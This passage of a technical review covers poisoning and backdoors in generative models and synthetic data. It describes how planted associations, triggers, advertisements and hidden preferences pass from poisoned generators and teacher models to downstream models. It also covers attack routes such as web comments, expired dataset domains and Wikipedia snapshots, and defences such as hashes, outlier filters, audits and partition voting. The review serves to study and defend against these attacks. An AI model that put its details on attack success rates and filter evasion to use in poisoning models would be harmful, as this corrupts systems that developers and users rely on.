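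The evidence that the attack leaves single-feature counts unchanged is strong for the training data, where it follows from the algebra, but weak for the generated pictures. No count differed significantly between clean and poisoned models, but the counts varied so much that only a large difference would have shown up. High cheekbones occur in 45% of the training pictures, but their measured share in the output of 20 GANs, half of them clean, ranged from 6% to 51% and was below 34% in all but two. Either the generators or the classifier handled this feature badly. A developer who compared the output with the training data would have flagged most of the models, whether or not they were poisoned.

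### Checking pairs of features

The obvious remedy is to compare pairs of features as well as single ones. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, use a network trained on pictures and text to estimate how strongly each picture shows each of 20 features. They then calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two collections of pictures for each feature and each pair of features.

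One experiment compared three sets of 10,000 celebrity photographs with identical numbers of men, women and people in glasses. In sets A and B only men wore glasses, and in set C only women did. On single features, A was about as far from B (1.52) as from C (1.51). On the pair "men" and "glasses", the distance was 5.68 between A and B and 251.34 between A and C. The average distance over all pairs was 6.14 between A and B and only 9.60 between A and C, so a reversed relation can go unnoticed unless somebody checks the pairs individually.

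The pair scores also revealed faults that FID did not. Of eight generator settings, ProjectedGAN had the worst pair score despite a middling FID of 5.45, and it produced babies with beards. A newer method, *RA-ClipScore* (2026), measures pairs in a similar way.

People who evaluate synthetic tables already check pairs of columns. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) reports errors for single columns and for pairs, both measured against the source table. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) passes a table if no correlation between numerical columns differs from its value in the real data by more than 0.15, and applies the same limit to a related measure for categorical columns.

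Neither kind of check detects poisoned source data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores favour biased output if the training set is biased. In the cat example, the source table contains the planted correlation of 0.4 and a faithful generator reproduces it, so the difference between them is zero. Comparing the output with a clean reference would reveal a large enough attack, but with a tolerance of 0.15, an attacker could still replace 7.5% of the records and pass.

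Mohus and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no clean copy. The developer calculates the association between every pair of labeled features in the training data, flags the most extreme pairs, and removes their associations by resampling, changing labels or running the attack in reverse. This takes little computation, since a table with 40 columns has only 780 pairs. Interpreting the result is much harder. Real data contain many strong relations, and a planted correlation of 0.2 won't stand out in a medical table that also records sex and pregnancy. A developer who removes a real relation, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, distorts the data. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that harmless associations can be stronger than planted ones, and suggest asking experts to review the flagged pairs or using a small trusted dataset. The check also requires labels, so it would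 miss an attack that uses an unlabeled feature.

Some planted patterns don't show up when columns are compared two at a time. In another experiment, Recasens and colleagues raised the share of high incomes among Black women and white men in the example rows and lowered it among white women and Black men. If the four groups are equally large and the shares are 80% and 20%, half the people of each gender and each race have high incomes. No two of these columns are correlated, although income depends heavily on the combination of race and gender. One of the language models reproduced this kind of pattern, and more strongly when it received more examples. To catch it, a developer would have to check groups of three columns, and a table with 40 columns has 9,880 such groups.

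### What a false association does to a medical study

Researchers already use synthetic patient records in place of real ones. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* repeated five clinical studies using synthetic records, and notes that the hospital's policy allows researchers to publish findings based on them. No study described here has tested associative poisoning on health records, so the consequences have to be worked out from the formula.

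An attacker could target a dataset of 10,000 patients, half of whom took a drug and half of whom recovered, with no connection between the two. If the attacker replaces records so that 70% of the treated patients recover, compared with 30% of the others, the odds of recovery become 5.4 times as high with the drug. A generator that copies only half of this correlation would still produce recovery rates of 60% and 40%, a difference that chance could hardly explain. Adjusting for age or sex wouldn't remove the effect unless the replaced records happened to correlate with those variables.

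An attacker who only wants a statistically significant result can replace far fewer records. In a table of N records, a correlation of about 2/√N is significant at the usual 5% level. If each feature appears in half the records, the attacker has to replace roughly √N of them, or about 100 out of 10,000 and 1,000 out of a million. This assumes that the generator fully reproduces the correlation and that the synthetic table is as large as the real one. In the smaller table, recovery rates of 51% and 49% in the two groups would be enough. A careful reader would dismiss such a small benefit, but an equally small increase in a serious side effect could matter.

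Synthetic records also produce false findings without any attack. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, simulated a clinical table with age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death, and analysed synthetic versions of it as if they were real. There were too many false positives, because the standard error, which expresses the uncertainty of an estimate, leaves out the uncertainty in the generator. For m synthetic records based on n real ones, the smallest adequate correction is

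corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + m/n)

When a synthetic dataset has as many records as the real one, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 1.41, and a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of about 17%. With ten synthetic patients for every real one, the rate is about 55%. These figures assume a simple statistical model of the correct form. For GANs and variational autoencoders, Decruyenaere and colleagues found too many false positives even after correcting the standard error, and *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes the problem as much more severe for such generators. A suspicious association in synthetic records may therefore be a false positive rather than the result of an attack, which makes attacks harder to recognise.

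The usual way to validate a synthetic dataset is to repeat the analysis on the original data. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?*, for example, compares correlations and odds ratios in synthetic patients with those in the source data. This comparison detects the generator's mistakes but not poisoning in the source data. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between replicating the results from the real data and drawing valid conclusions about the population. Synthetic data generated from a poisoned source can replicate that source's results exactly and still lead to invalid conclusions about the population.

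*Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health*, a review, warns that synthetic records may distort relations among diagnoses, drugs and outcomes, and recommends checking them against real held-out data. But if an attacker has altered a hospital's records to make a drug appear to work, and the hospital then holds out a random fifth of them, the drug will appear to work in that fifth too. The comparison therefore has to use records the attacker could not reach, such as those of another hospital.

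## How generated data passes an attack to the next model

An attack on a generator reaches the next model only if something the attacker planted gets into the generated data. Take the company that buys 100,000 generated photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, to train its classifier. Suppose an attacker has trained the supplier's generator to draw a lorry whenever a prompt contains a certain rare word. If the supplier only uses the prompts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", it gets normal pictures, and the backdoor doesn't affect the company's classifier.

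The attacker could instead put a faint pattern on the dog photographs in the generator's training data. The generator would learn to associate dogs with the pattern, so each of the 50,000 requests for a dog could produce an image that contains it. The classifier might then acquire a clean-label backdoor triggered by the pattern, even if the attacker never had access to the company's data.

For an attack to spread, then, ordinary requests must bring the planted content out. If q is the share of requests that touch the planted subject, and s is the share of those requests for which the generator produces the planted content, then

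planted share of the generated data = q · s

For the rare word, q is zero, so the attack doesn't spread even if it always works on the generator. For the pattern on dogs, q is 50%. Associative poisoning also meets the condition, because ordinary requests for cats bring out a planted link between black fur and red collars.

### Planted text rarely comes out

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted content ends up in the synthetic text that poisoned language models generate, in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*. They poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B. Some attacks slanted the model's answers on one subject, such as a politician, or taught it a false fact. Others planted backdoors activated by triggers. The team then asked the poisoned models ordinary questions from public collections and searched the answers for planted content.

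The paper summarises the planted share as below 0.1%, but this was true of only 12 of the 21 combinations of attack and goal, and the highest share was 1.1%. Every result was still below the 2% in the poisoned training data, although most of the backdoors worked more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

The explanation is that q, the share of questions that touch the planted subject, is small. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million questions from three collections, and in four comparisons q was 0.00%, 0.09%, 0.23% and 0.24%. At 0.24%, an attack that succeeds on every relevant question would put only 12 planted answers into a set of 5,000. Poisoning more of the upstream model's training data hardly helps the attacker, because it can raise s to 100% at most and doesn't change which questions the next developer asks.

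Liang and colleagues infer that downstream models trained on such text are unlikely to pick up the attack. This is more likely to hold for attacks that use a rare trigger than for attacks that slant answers on a subject. Ordinary questions don't contain a rare trigger, so the downstream model is never trained on the trigger and the planted behaviour together. But if q is 0.24%, a million generated answers would include about 2,400 on the slanted subject. If the upstream model slants all of them, the downstream model gets no balanced answers on the subject from this source. The Nightshade experiments suggest that what a model learns about a subject depends on the examples related to it, not on their share of the whole collection.

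An attacker can also design an attack to spread to the next model through synthetic data. Liang and colleagues built an attack of this kind that planted content in up to 88% of the synthetic answers. They report that it affected models trained on those answers about as strongly as the model that generated them.

### When the downstream developer asks for the poisoned task

An ordinary poisoning attack can spread if it targets a task that the next developer is sure to request. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested this with summaries of product reviews in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They added 25 poisoned examples to the 10,000 used to fine-tune a teacher model, so that its summaries would advertise an invented company. They then trained a smaller student model on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, 500 for each of ten tasks, including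 the review summaries.

The teacher inserted the advertisement into 69.4% of its summaries and the student into 76.9%. Neither inserted it on other tasks, and both scored about as well as clean models on a general knowledge test. Here q was 10%, so about 7% of the student's training answers should have contained the advertisement. That is almost 30 times the maximum share implied by Liang and colleagues' figures for ordinary questions.

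Chaudhari and colleagues say that the student amplified the bias. The evidence is weak in the summary task, where the student and teacher differed by 7.5 points and results varied by a similar amount between three runs. It is stronger in another experiment, which spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the company in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. This is probably because the advertisement appeared in only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but more than two-thirds of the student's, so the student was more likely to learn it as a normal part of any answer.

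### Marks in generated pictures

Developers who use generated pictures to train a classifier usually request every label many times, so an attacker who marks all the pictures of one label can expect a large q. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an attacker adds a faint mark to the training pictures of one CIFAR-10 label and trains a diffusion model from scratch on the full dataset. The victim asks this model for equal numbers of all ten labels, mixes the generated pictures with an equal number of real ones, and trains a ResNet-18 classifier on the mix.

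If the generator reproduces the mark on every picture of the chosen label, 5% of the classifier's training pictures carry it. If the attacker marked only half the pictures of that label, the expected share is 2.5%. The table compares the backdoor's success rate with that of a direct attack, in which the attacker puts the same share of marked pictures straight into the classifier's training data. Label-consistent is the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, and SIG is a method that adds a regular pattern of stripes.

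| Mark | Direct, 5% | Through generator, all marked | Direct, 2.5% | Through generator, half marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Label-consistent | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

When every picture with the label was marked, the backdoor worked between 63% and nearly 100% of the time. Passing through the generator didn't lower the success rate of the two simpler marks, but it lowered the rates of Narcissus and COMBAT, which rely on finer detail, by 35 and 23 percentage points. Marking only half the pictures reduced the success rate of three of the four marks much more through the generator than directly. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator reproducing a mark less consistently when it has also been trained on pictures of the same kind of object without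 the mark.

That limits what an outsider could do by putting altered pictures on the web, because they would rarely control even half the pictures of a label. Someone who trains and publishes a generator can mark every picture of a label that it produces.

The victim would have had little reason to suspect the pictures. Classifiers trained with them labelled 94.2% to 94.4% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained on real pictures alone. The generators' FID was also almost the same as a clean generator's. The Inception Score, which measures how varied the pictures are and how confidently a classifier recognises them, changed more. It was 16.0 for SIG, compared with 10.0 for the clean generator. A developer with both generators might have noticed the difference, but someone who downloads a single generator has nothing to compare it with.

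The attack also worked on larger pictures, though less well. With a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 256-by-256-pixel photographs, SIG succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the direct attack.

### Why compression and denoising erase fine marks

Few people train a large image generator from scratch, because it takes hundreds of hours of computing, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion takes about an hour. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on images of golf balls marked with the COMBAT trigger, the backdoor in the downstream model worked only 2.5% of the time.

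Even that figure may consist mostly of ordinary errors. The classifier mislabelled 15.7% of clean pictures. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would label about 1.7% of pictures of other objects as golf balls without any attack.

Compression can remove much of the mark. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values, into a code of 4,096 numbers. The decoder can't recover every pixel from this code, so it restores the main shapes and fills in plausible texture. A pattern that changes neighbouring pixels by a few brightness steps has little effect on the picture as a whole, so the autoencoder blurs it or leaves it out.

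Denoising removes more, because the added noise hides a faint mark, just as it hides the small changes in attacks on the denoiser. Halfway through the diffusion process, failing to account for a mark of ten brightness steps raises the network's squared error by only about 0.006, compared with a noise variance of 1. Training therefore does little to make the network learn the mark, and during sampling the network tends to remove faint traces of the mark along with the noise.

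COMBAT's mark also varies from picture to picture, so its examples, unlike Nightshade's, don't all push the network in the same direction. In addition, Stable Diffusion has already learned what unmarked golf balls look like from a huge collection of images, and brief fine-tuning does little to change that.

Lu and colleagues later used modified methods to raise the success rate of attacks on fine-tuned generators from 2.5% to 46.5%. It is unclear how far their results apply to other designs. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on backdoors spreading through generated data comes from diffusion models, and that newer flow-based generators may behave differently.

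### Backdoors in conditional diffusion

Some suppliers control their pictures more closely by giving the generator a second image as a guide. ControlNet, a widely used add-on for diffusion models, takes an outline or a depth map and makes the generated picture follow it. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNets so that a small logo in the guide image would trigger an explicit picture chosen by the attacker instead of the requested one.

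The experiments used two versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on 1,000 pictures from each of two collections. With 1% to 10% of the pictures poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 64% to 100%. An output counted as a success only if one network classified it as explicit and another rated it similar to the attacker's picture. More poison didn't always raise the success rate. For faces and Stable Diffusion 2, it was 98% at 1% poison, 74% at 5% and 92% at 10%.

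Without the logo, the poisoned ControlNets produced normal pictures. This hides the backdoor from users, but it also stops the attack from spreading, because a supplier who uses clean guide images gets clean synthetic data. Lapid and Dubin showed that a generator used in such pipelines can carry a backdoor, but they did not train a downstream model to test whether the backdoor reaches it. A supplier who makes outlines from photographs found on the web might pick up the logo by accident, but an explicit picture labelled "cat" would be easy to spot.

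### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the attacks described so far, the planted content had to appear in the generated data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called subliminal learning, in which a student model can acquire a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait.

In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then take a student that starts from the same base model as the teacher, fine-tune it on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

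Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ran this experiment with 100,000 answers per teacher. When asked which animal they love, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher told to hate cats gave the same answer 39% of the time, so they mainly picked up the topic and not the attitude. They did pick up the attitude when the trait was about the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

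The effect can carry over to generated images. When Amjith and colleagues used a student model that had inherited a preference for cats as the text encoder of an image generator, and prompted it with "My favorite cute creature", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points. Preferences for colours and art styles hardly showed up in the pictures.

#### How numbers can carry a preference

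Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal values. If h is the internal state, the instruction to love cats shifts it on average by

v = E[h(with the instruction) − h(with a neutral instruction)]

When this shift was removed from the teacher while it wrote numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. During fine-tuning, the student's internal state moved in nearly the same direction as v.

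A simplified example shows how numbers alone can pass on a preference for "cat". Before a language model picks a token, it gives each token i a score wᵢ · h, where h is the model's internal state. Adding a vector v to h changes the score by wᵢ · v. This may raise the score for "cat" a lot and the score for "37" by only 0.05, which makes "37" about 5% more common. In 100,000 two-digit numbers, "37" would then appear about 1,050 times instead of 1,000, a difference that could be chance. But v slightly changes the frequency of all 100 possible numbers, and these changes together form a pattern. Fine-tuning a student model on the numbers moves its internal state in a direction that reproduces the pattern. If the student has the same base model, that direction is close to v, so its score for "cat" rises too.

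A student with a different base model represents cats by a different direction, so the same number frequencies push it toward something else. Gupta and colleagues found the same obstacle for attacks on internal values. Blank and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen and OLMo, and found that adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

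#### How reliable the effect is

An attacker could not count on subliminal learning even with a shared base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. LoRA, a common method that needs less computation than full fine-tuning, keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

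B has r columns and A has r rows, so a small rank r allows only simple corrections, while α sets their size. The original Qwen model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Students trained on data from a teacher with a preference for wolves named one in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

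The student also needed the same standing instructions in testing as in training. At rank 32, leaving out Qwen's default instructions in the test reduced the share of wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an unstable channel. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues observed it in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them, so it isn't clear whether low-rank training is always necessary.

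A shared base model is a realistic condition, since a developer may well write training examples with an open model and then fine-tune that same model. Some attacks of this kind may not need a shared base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack that passed hidden preferences between different model families. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it.

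### Model collapse needs no attacker

Generated data can also damage the next model without any tampering. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) traces the term "model collapse" to Shumailov and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to describe a model getting worse with each round of training on generated data until the model is useless.

Rare cases usually disappear first. Suppose one cat in 1,000 is hairless and a generator has learned this rate perfectly. If a developer trains the next generator only on 1,000 of its cat pictures, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them shows a hairless cat. The next generator then has no examples of hairless cats to learn from, and neither do later ones trained only on its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists this kind of sampling error as one of three causes. The others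 are that a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and that training may not find the best version the model could represent. All three errors build up from one generation to the next.

How much generated data a developer can safely use depends partly on what counts as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes collapse as inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites another proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model that has stopped improving may still be stable and useful.

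In poisoning, unlike collapse, the attacker chooses how the output changes. Collapse makes pictures less varied, which a developer may notice, but a planted pattern can leave the variety intact. The pattern can also fade over several generations, because generators copy imperfectly. If each generator reproduces half of the correlation in its training data, a planted correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.2 in the first generator's output and 0.1 in the second's. The poisoning experiments above stop after one downstream model, so they don't show whether real attacks fade like this or grow, as the advertisements did on unfamiliar tasks.

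The usual remedy for collapse is to add newly collected data in every round, which restores rare cases such as hairless cats. This helps against poisoning only if the new data are clean, and an attacker who has already altered pictures on the web may have altered the new ones too.

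## How poisoned data gets in and what keeps it out

An attacker can get altered records into a training set through web pages, public datasets, paid annotators, downloaded models or synthetic data. The defences differ because the developer can check different things in each case.

### Web pages

Many web pages contain text that strangers have added, for instance in comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data:

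P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short poisoned ones. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters of one open training pipeline, which check language, length, repetition and quality. Overall, about 0.13% of all the pages examined had a poisoned comment that made it through both extraction and filtering.

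At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, the number that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may be far too few.

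The filters hardly distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed. They score a page as a whole, so one bad comment barely changes the result. Advertisements didn't work as a way to insert poison, because their content loads separately and doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean instruction training reduced these figures to 54.0% and 51.3%, removing most of the effect. However, the everyday backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived such training in a larger model.

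A developer could strip comments from pages, give less weight to pages that anyone can post on, or compare two crawls of a page and flag new text. Stripping comments also discards useful discussion, and comparing crawls misses poison present in both. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the planted claims intact.

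### Propaganda and protest

Organised attempts to influence language models through the web are well documented, but their effect on training is not. The best-known case is the Pravda network of about 150 websites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

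In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that few other sites covered. Researchers call these gaps in coverage data voids.

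These chatbots could search the web, so a false answer doesn't show that the model learned the claim in training. This matters because a company can drop a website from its search results within hours, but may have to retrain a model to remove a learned claim.

Two later studies also concern search. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. That figure is high partly because the study chose topics with little mainstream coverage (data voids). In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Pravda sites made up only 1% of those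 citations, and most of the rest were openly state-run. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources.

Leaked plans show that some propagandists do intend to influence AI models. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The company also planned sites resembling Wikipedia, at least three of which went online before their hosting provider blocked them. The documents are not evidence that these efforts affected any model.

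The strongest evidence of an effect through training concerns ordinary propaganda, which can influence models without anyone planting it for that purpose. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection, or 1.64%, matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They then trained Llama 2 13B further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with an influence from state media in their training data but doesn't prove it.

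Smaller languages are more exposed to poisoned data. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data available in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) addresses Russian propaganda by filtering Russian-language text on topics where the law suppresses opposing views, but this only helps with topics the developers have thought of.

Protesters have also begun to poison data openly. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that gives website owners links to faulty code, which the owners can hide on their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. Landymore relies on a report in The Register and leaves open how many owners will join and whether companies can filter the code out. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group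 with 46,000 followers and says that such groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up a false claim without any training, and neither article shows that a model learned anything from the protesters' data.

### Public datasets

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainer collected the addresses, and by then an address may belong to someone else. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that for $60 a year an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

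The researchers bought a few such domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic copies of it. A malicious edit made shortly before the copying can remain in the copy even if editors soon remove it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits, and their estimate ignores the limits and bans that would stop many real attempts. They also checked two image datasets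 for signs that someone had already used the domain attack and found none.

After Carlini and colleagues alerted the datasets' maintainers, the maintainers of six, including LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. For Wikipedia, they proposed delaying the release of each copy by a day so that it could include later corrections. Editors would then catch 90% of malicious edits in time, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

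Checking hashes stops the domain attack completely, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving pictures. A looser fingerprint would accept resized pictures, but attackers can design pictures that pass it. Three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes. Hash checks also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers computed its hash.

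### Paid annotators

Annotators label pictures or choose the better of two answers, so a dishonest one can poison a dataset without altering any file. A common precaution is to have three people label each picture and take the majority. If 2% of the annotators work for an attacker and the company assigns pictures at random, the attacker controls at least two of the three labels on only 0.12% of pictures. But if one person runs enough accounts to make up 20% of the workforce, that person controls the majority on 10.4% of pictures. Majority labelling does nothing against clean-label poisoning, because the labels in that attack are correct. Preferences are harder to check than labels, since honest people often disagree about which answer is better.

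#### Filters for unusual records

Developers can also look for records that don't fit in with the others. A simple outlier filter removes pictures whose features lie far from the average for their label. The spectral-signature method looks for a group of records that all deviate in the same way. If hᵢ is the list of features that a network computes for picture i, h̄ is the average for its label and v is the direction in which the features vary most, each picture gets the score

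(v · (hᵢ − h̄))²

and the developer removes the pictures with the highest scores.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures labeled "dog" contain a trigger that shifts their features by five standard deviations in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to about 2.2 times normal, which may be enough to make it the direction of greatest variance. If so, the poisoned pictures score about 22 times as high as the clean ones on average. If the trigger shifts the features by only one standard deviation, the variance rises by about 5% and ordinary differences between dogs hide the poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that such defences have also failed against attackers who adapt to them.

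A more basic limitation of filters that judge records one at a time is that they can't detect poison that only changes how often ordinary records appear. In the altered cat collection, the attacker added 1,000 of the 3,500 pictures of black cats with red collars, but every picture is a genuine photograph of an ordinary cat. A filter can't tell the added pictures from the other 2,500, and removing all 3,500 would create a new false pattern in which black cats never wear red collars. Spreading a preference thinly over many harmless answers has a similar effect. The Phantom Transfer attack did this and got past a language model that Draganov and colleagues had told exactly how the attack worked.

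### Downloaded models

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, or add an adapter, a small file of corrections such as LoRA produces. As Li and colleagues point out, an attacker can publish a poisoned adapter on a sharing site and wait for people to merge it into their models. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that, in a demonstration, security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an openly available model in an hour for less than $100.

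A matching hash confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but it doesn't protect the buyer from a malicious publisher, so the buyer also has to examine the model itself.

#### Searching for a trigger

For a classifier, the developer can look for the smallest patch that makes pictures of everything else receive a given label t:

minimise the average of L(x with the patch, t) + λ · (area of the patch)

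Here λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The developer repeats the search for every label. If a patch of 9 pixels makes the classifier label nearly every picture "bird", while every other label needs at least 100 pixels, the small patch is probably close to a planted trigger. The search works poorly for faint triggers that cover the whole picture, because it favours patches with a small area.

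Language models are much harder to search because there are too many possible token sequences to try them all. The developer also has to decide what to look for, since there is no short list of labels to try and the planted behaviour could be anything from gibberish to a harmful command.

#### Retraining and audits

Retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if no one has found the trigger, but it works best when the developer knows which behaviour to correct. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Retraining also carries a risk, because they found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

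An audit tests the finished model. The auditor may ask it about its preferences, have another model question it at length, or write the beginning of an answer and let the model continue. Audits sometimes exposed Phantom Transfer when the filters had not, but did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, an audit with 10,000 such prompts has only a 1% chance of including it.

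### Synthetic data

A buyer of synthetic data usually can't inspect the records that the generator learned from. A provenance record partly makes up for this by listing the source data, the generator version, the prompts and any later changes to the files. Each company in the chain signs its own entries. If someone later discovers that the generator was poisoned, the buyer can use the record to identify the models trained on its output and retrain them.

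A complete and honest provenance record can still describe poisoned data. A supplier might correctly state that its cat pictures came from a generator trained on a certain web collection, without knowing that someone had altered the collection. Signatures show only who handled the data, not whether the data are accurate.

### A guarantee by voting

Filters and audits depend on recognising poisoned data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a defence that works without identifying it. The defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content, so an attacker who adds a record can't change which parts the other records go to.

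Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 600 classifiers label a picture "cat", 300 "dog" and 100 something else. In the worst case, one altered record completely controls the classifier trained on its part and turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. That narrows the gap by two. After 149 such changes "cat" still wins by 451 to 449, and after 150 the votes are level. The result therefore survives about 150 altered records, whatever the attacker puts in them. In general, it is safe against k changes if

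(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2k

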